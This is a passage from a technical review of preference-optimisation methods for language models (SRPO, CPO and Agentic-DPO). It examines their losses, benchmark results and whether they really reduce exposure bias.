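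$$\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid y_l,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid y_l,x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid y_l,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid y_l,x)}\right]-\frac12\right)^2$$

which teaches the model to write the better response instead of copying the draft. A matching term uses $y_w$ as the draft and teaches the model to leave it alone. The rest of the loss trains the model's first answers, with the aim that even the best reviser could improve them only slightly.

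Choi and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on the summarisation task, using GPT-4 to compare its summaries with human ones. On news articles, which the model hadn't been trained on, SRPO won 90% of comparisons after five revisions, 15 percentage points more than DPO. Revision didn't improve the DPO model's summaries, but that model hadn't been trained to revise.

They also claim that SRPO's best policy, unlike DPO's, doesn't depend on which responses the dataset contains. Their example has three responses, A, B and C. A beats B 99% of the time, while C beats A 70% of the time and B 75% of the time, so C is best. When all three were equally common in the data, SRPO, DPO and IPO all chose C. When 70% of the data was B, SRPO still chose C, but DPO and IPO switched to A. IPO's solution depends on each response's average win rate against the dataset's responses, and A's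 average rose to 81%, compared with 71% for C, because A was usually compared with B.

These preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. Under that model, if C usually beats A and A almost always beats B, then C must beat B more than 99% of the time. When preferences fit the model and the data covers every response, DPO's optimum doesn't depend on the dataset's proportions either. SRPO also can't learn about responses that never occur in the data, so its independence from these proportions doesn't solve the problem of missing prefixes.

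Strictly speaking, SRPO does not remove exposure bias. In training, both the drafts and the revisions come from the dataset, but in use the model revises its own drafts and writes each token of a revision after tokens it wrote itself. The experiment does show that training on fixed pairs can carry over to the model's own drafts, which did not happen with Pair-SFT on programs. Summaries may be easier to revise, since a reviser can improve almost any summary without finding a specific error. With five revisions, the model also writes six summaries instead of one, so some of the gain comes from the extra computation.

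### Contrasting whole sequences

Feng, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization*, present their method, CPO, as a way to bridge the mismatch between training and generation. Like SPIN, it prefers the dataset's response $y_1$ and needs no human comparisons, but it contrasts $y_1$ with several negative examples at once:

$$L_{\mathrm{CPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{e^{\hat r(x,y_1)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{\hat r(x,y_j)}}\right]$$

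With one negative example, this loss is the same as the DPO loss. The researchers usually used 11 negative examples and tried four ways of making them. The model could write the whole example, or the program could use the response to another prompt, cut the correct response short, or replace 15% of the correct response's tokens with the model's predictions. In some versions, the loss also ranked the negative examples by similarity to the correct response.

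The table shows how often GPT-3.5 preferred the output of OpenLlama-3B to the dataset's response on an instruction-following task.

| Training | Updates | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 200 | 50.5% |
| CPO, negatives written by the model | 200 | 56.0% |
| CPO, negatives written by the model and ranked | 200 | 64.3% |
| Next-token prediction | 1,000 | 52.2% |
| CPO, mixture of the other three kinds | 1,000 | 57.6% |
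| CPO, mixture of the other three kinds, ranked | 1,000 | 60.8% |

A parallel version of scheduled sampling reached only 27.0%. DPO reached 55.5%, but its rejected responses were deliberately unhelpful ones from GPT-3.5, so the result isn't a good test of DPO on the model's own mistakes.

The best version gained 13.8 points over next-token prediction, but 8.3 of those appeared only when the researchers added the ranking. The ranking gives the model more information about which responses are good, whatever their prefixes. CPO also gained 5.4 points without ranking and 8.6 with it when the model had written none of the negative examples in full. Most of the benefit therefore didn't require the model's own prefixes, and the results don't show that exposure bias fell.

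On a second task, continuing Wikipedia articles, CPO used continuations from other articles as negative examples. CPO alone scored 45.5%, compared with 50.8% for next-token prediction. Averaging the parameters of the two trained models, with 90% of the weight on the next-token prediction model, gave 53.8%.

### Sampling one action at a time

With agents, it is possible to sample the model's individual actions without running a whole task. *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) starts from recorded expert runs. At each step, it samples four possible next actions from the current model, given the expert's history so far, without executing any of them. It discards those that are invalid or equivalent to the expert's action, then uses the most probable remaining action as the rejected response and the expert's action as the chosen one.

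This is a form of SPIN for single actions. Every step in the history is the expert's, so the agent never sees the consequences of its own mistakes in training. Chen and Yuille acknowledge that their method can't cover the new situations an agent creates over a long task. Within an action, the model's own tokens occur only in the rejected response.

They combine the DPO loss with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. To vary the data, the program rewrites actions in different formats and sometimes inserts an earlier mistake and its correction into the history while keeping the next action the same. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method in which the agent carries out complete tasks.

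| Training | Tool use (StableToolBench) | Customer service (τ-bench retail) | Websites (Mind2Web) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 78.5% | 21.7% | 45.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on varied data | 92.2% | 23.8% | 52.4% |
| GRPO | 88.6% | 40.0% | – |
| Agentic-DPO | 94.1% | 41.4% | 64.4% |

An update took 1.6 times as long as in supervised fine-tuning, compared with 13.6 times for GRPO. The method still matched GRPO on the customer service tasks, which is impressive because an agent that trains only on an expert's histories should be at a disadvantage in long conversations.

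It is less clear that the contrast with the model's own actions produced the gain. Chen and Yuille prove that if the rejected action is a plain sample from the model, the first DPO update points in the same direction as supervised fine-tuning. If the supervised loss has weight $\lambda$, the size of the combined first update is proportional to $\lambda + \beta/2$. They used $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.008$, so by this formula the contrast contributes less than 1% of that update.

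I find it hard to see how so small a term could raise success in customer service from 23.8% to 41.4%. The term could have more effect than the formula suggests because the method always rejects the most probable mistake, or because the program scales the two losses differently. But the contrastive stage also includes further supervised training, which may account for some of the gain. When the researchers removed the supervised loss from this stage, the 2-billion-parameter model's score on tool use fell from 90.9% to 72.5%, below the 83.4% it scored with supervised fine-tuning on the varied data.

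The inserted mistakes may be more relevant to exposure bias than the rejected actions, because they are the only part of the method that puts errors into the history. Without them, the same model's score fell by 1.7 points on the standard tool-use tasks and by 7.0 points on altered versions, such as ones with renamed tools. However, these mistakes are artificial and already corrected, and the altered tasks tested whether the agent could cope with an unfamiliar format, not whether it could recover from its own errors.

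The customer service score comes from complete runs, in which the agent's mistakes affect its later steps, but the score can rise without the agent getting better at recovering from them. If a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it, raising the accuracy of each step from 92.6% to 95.7% is enough to raise the success rate from 21.7% to 41.4%.
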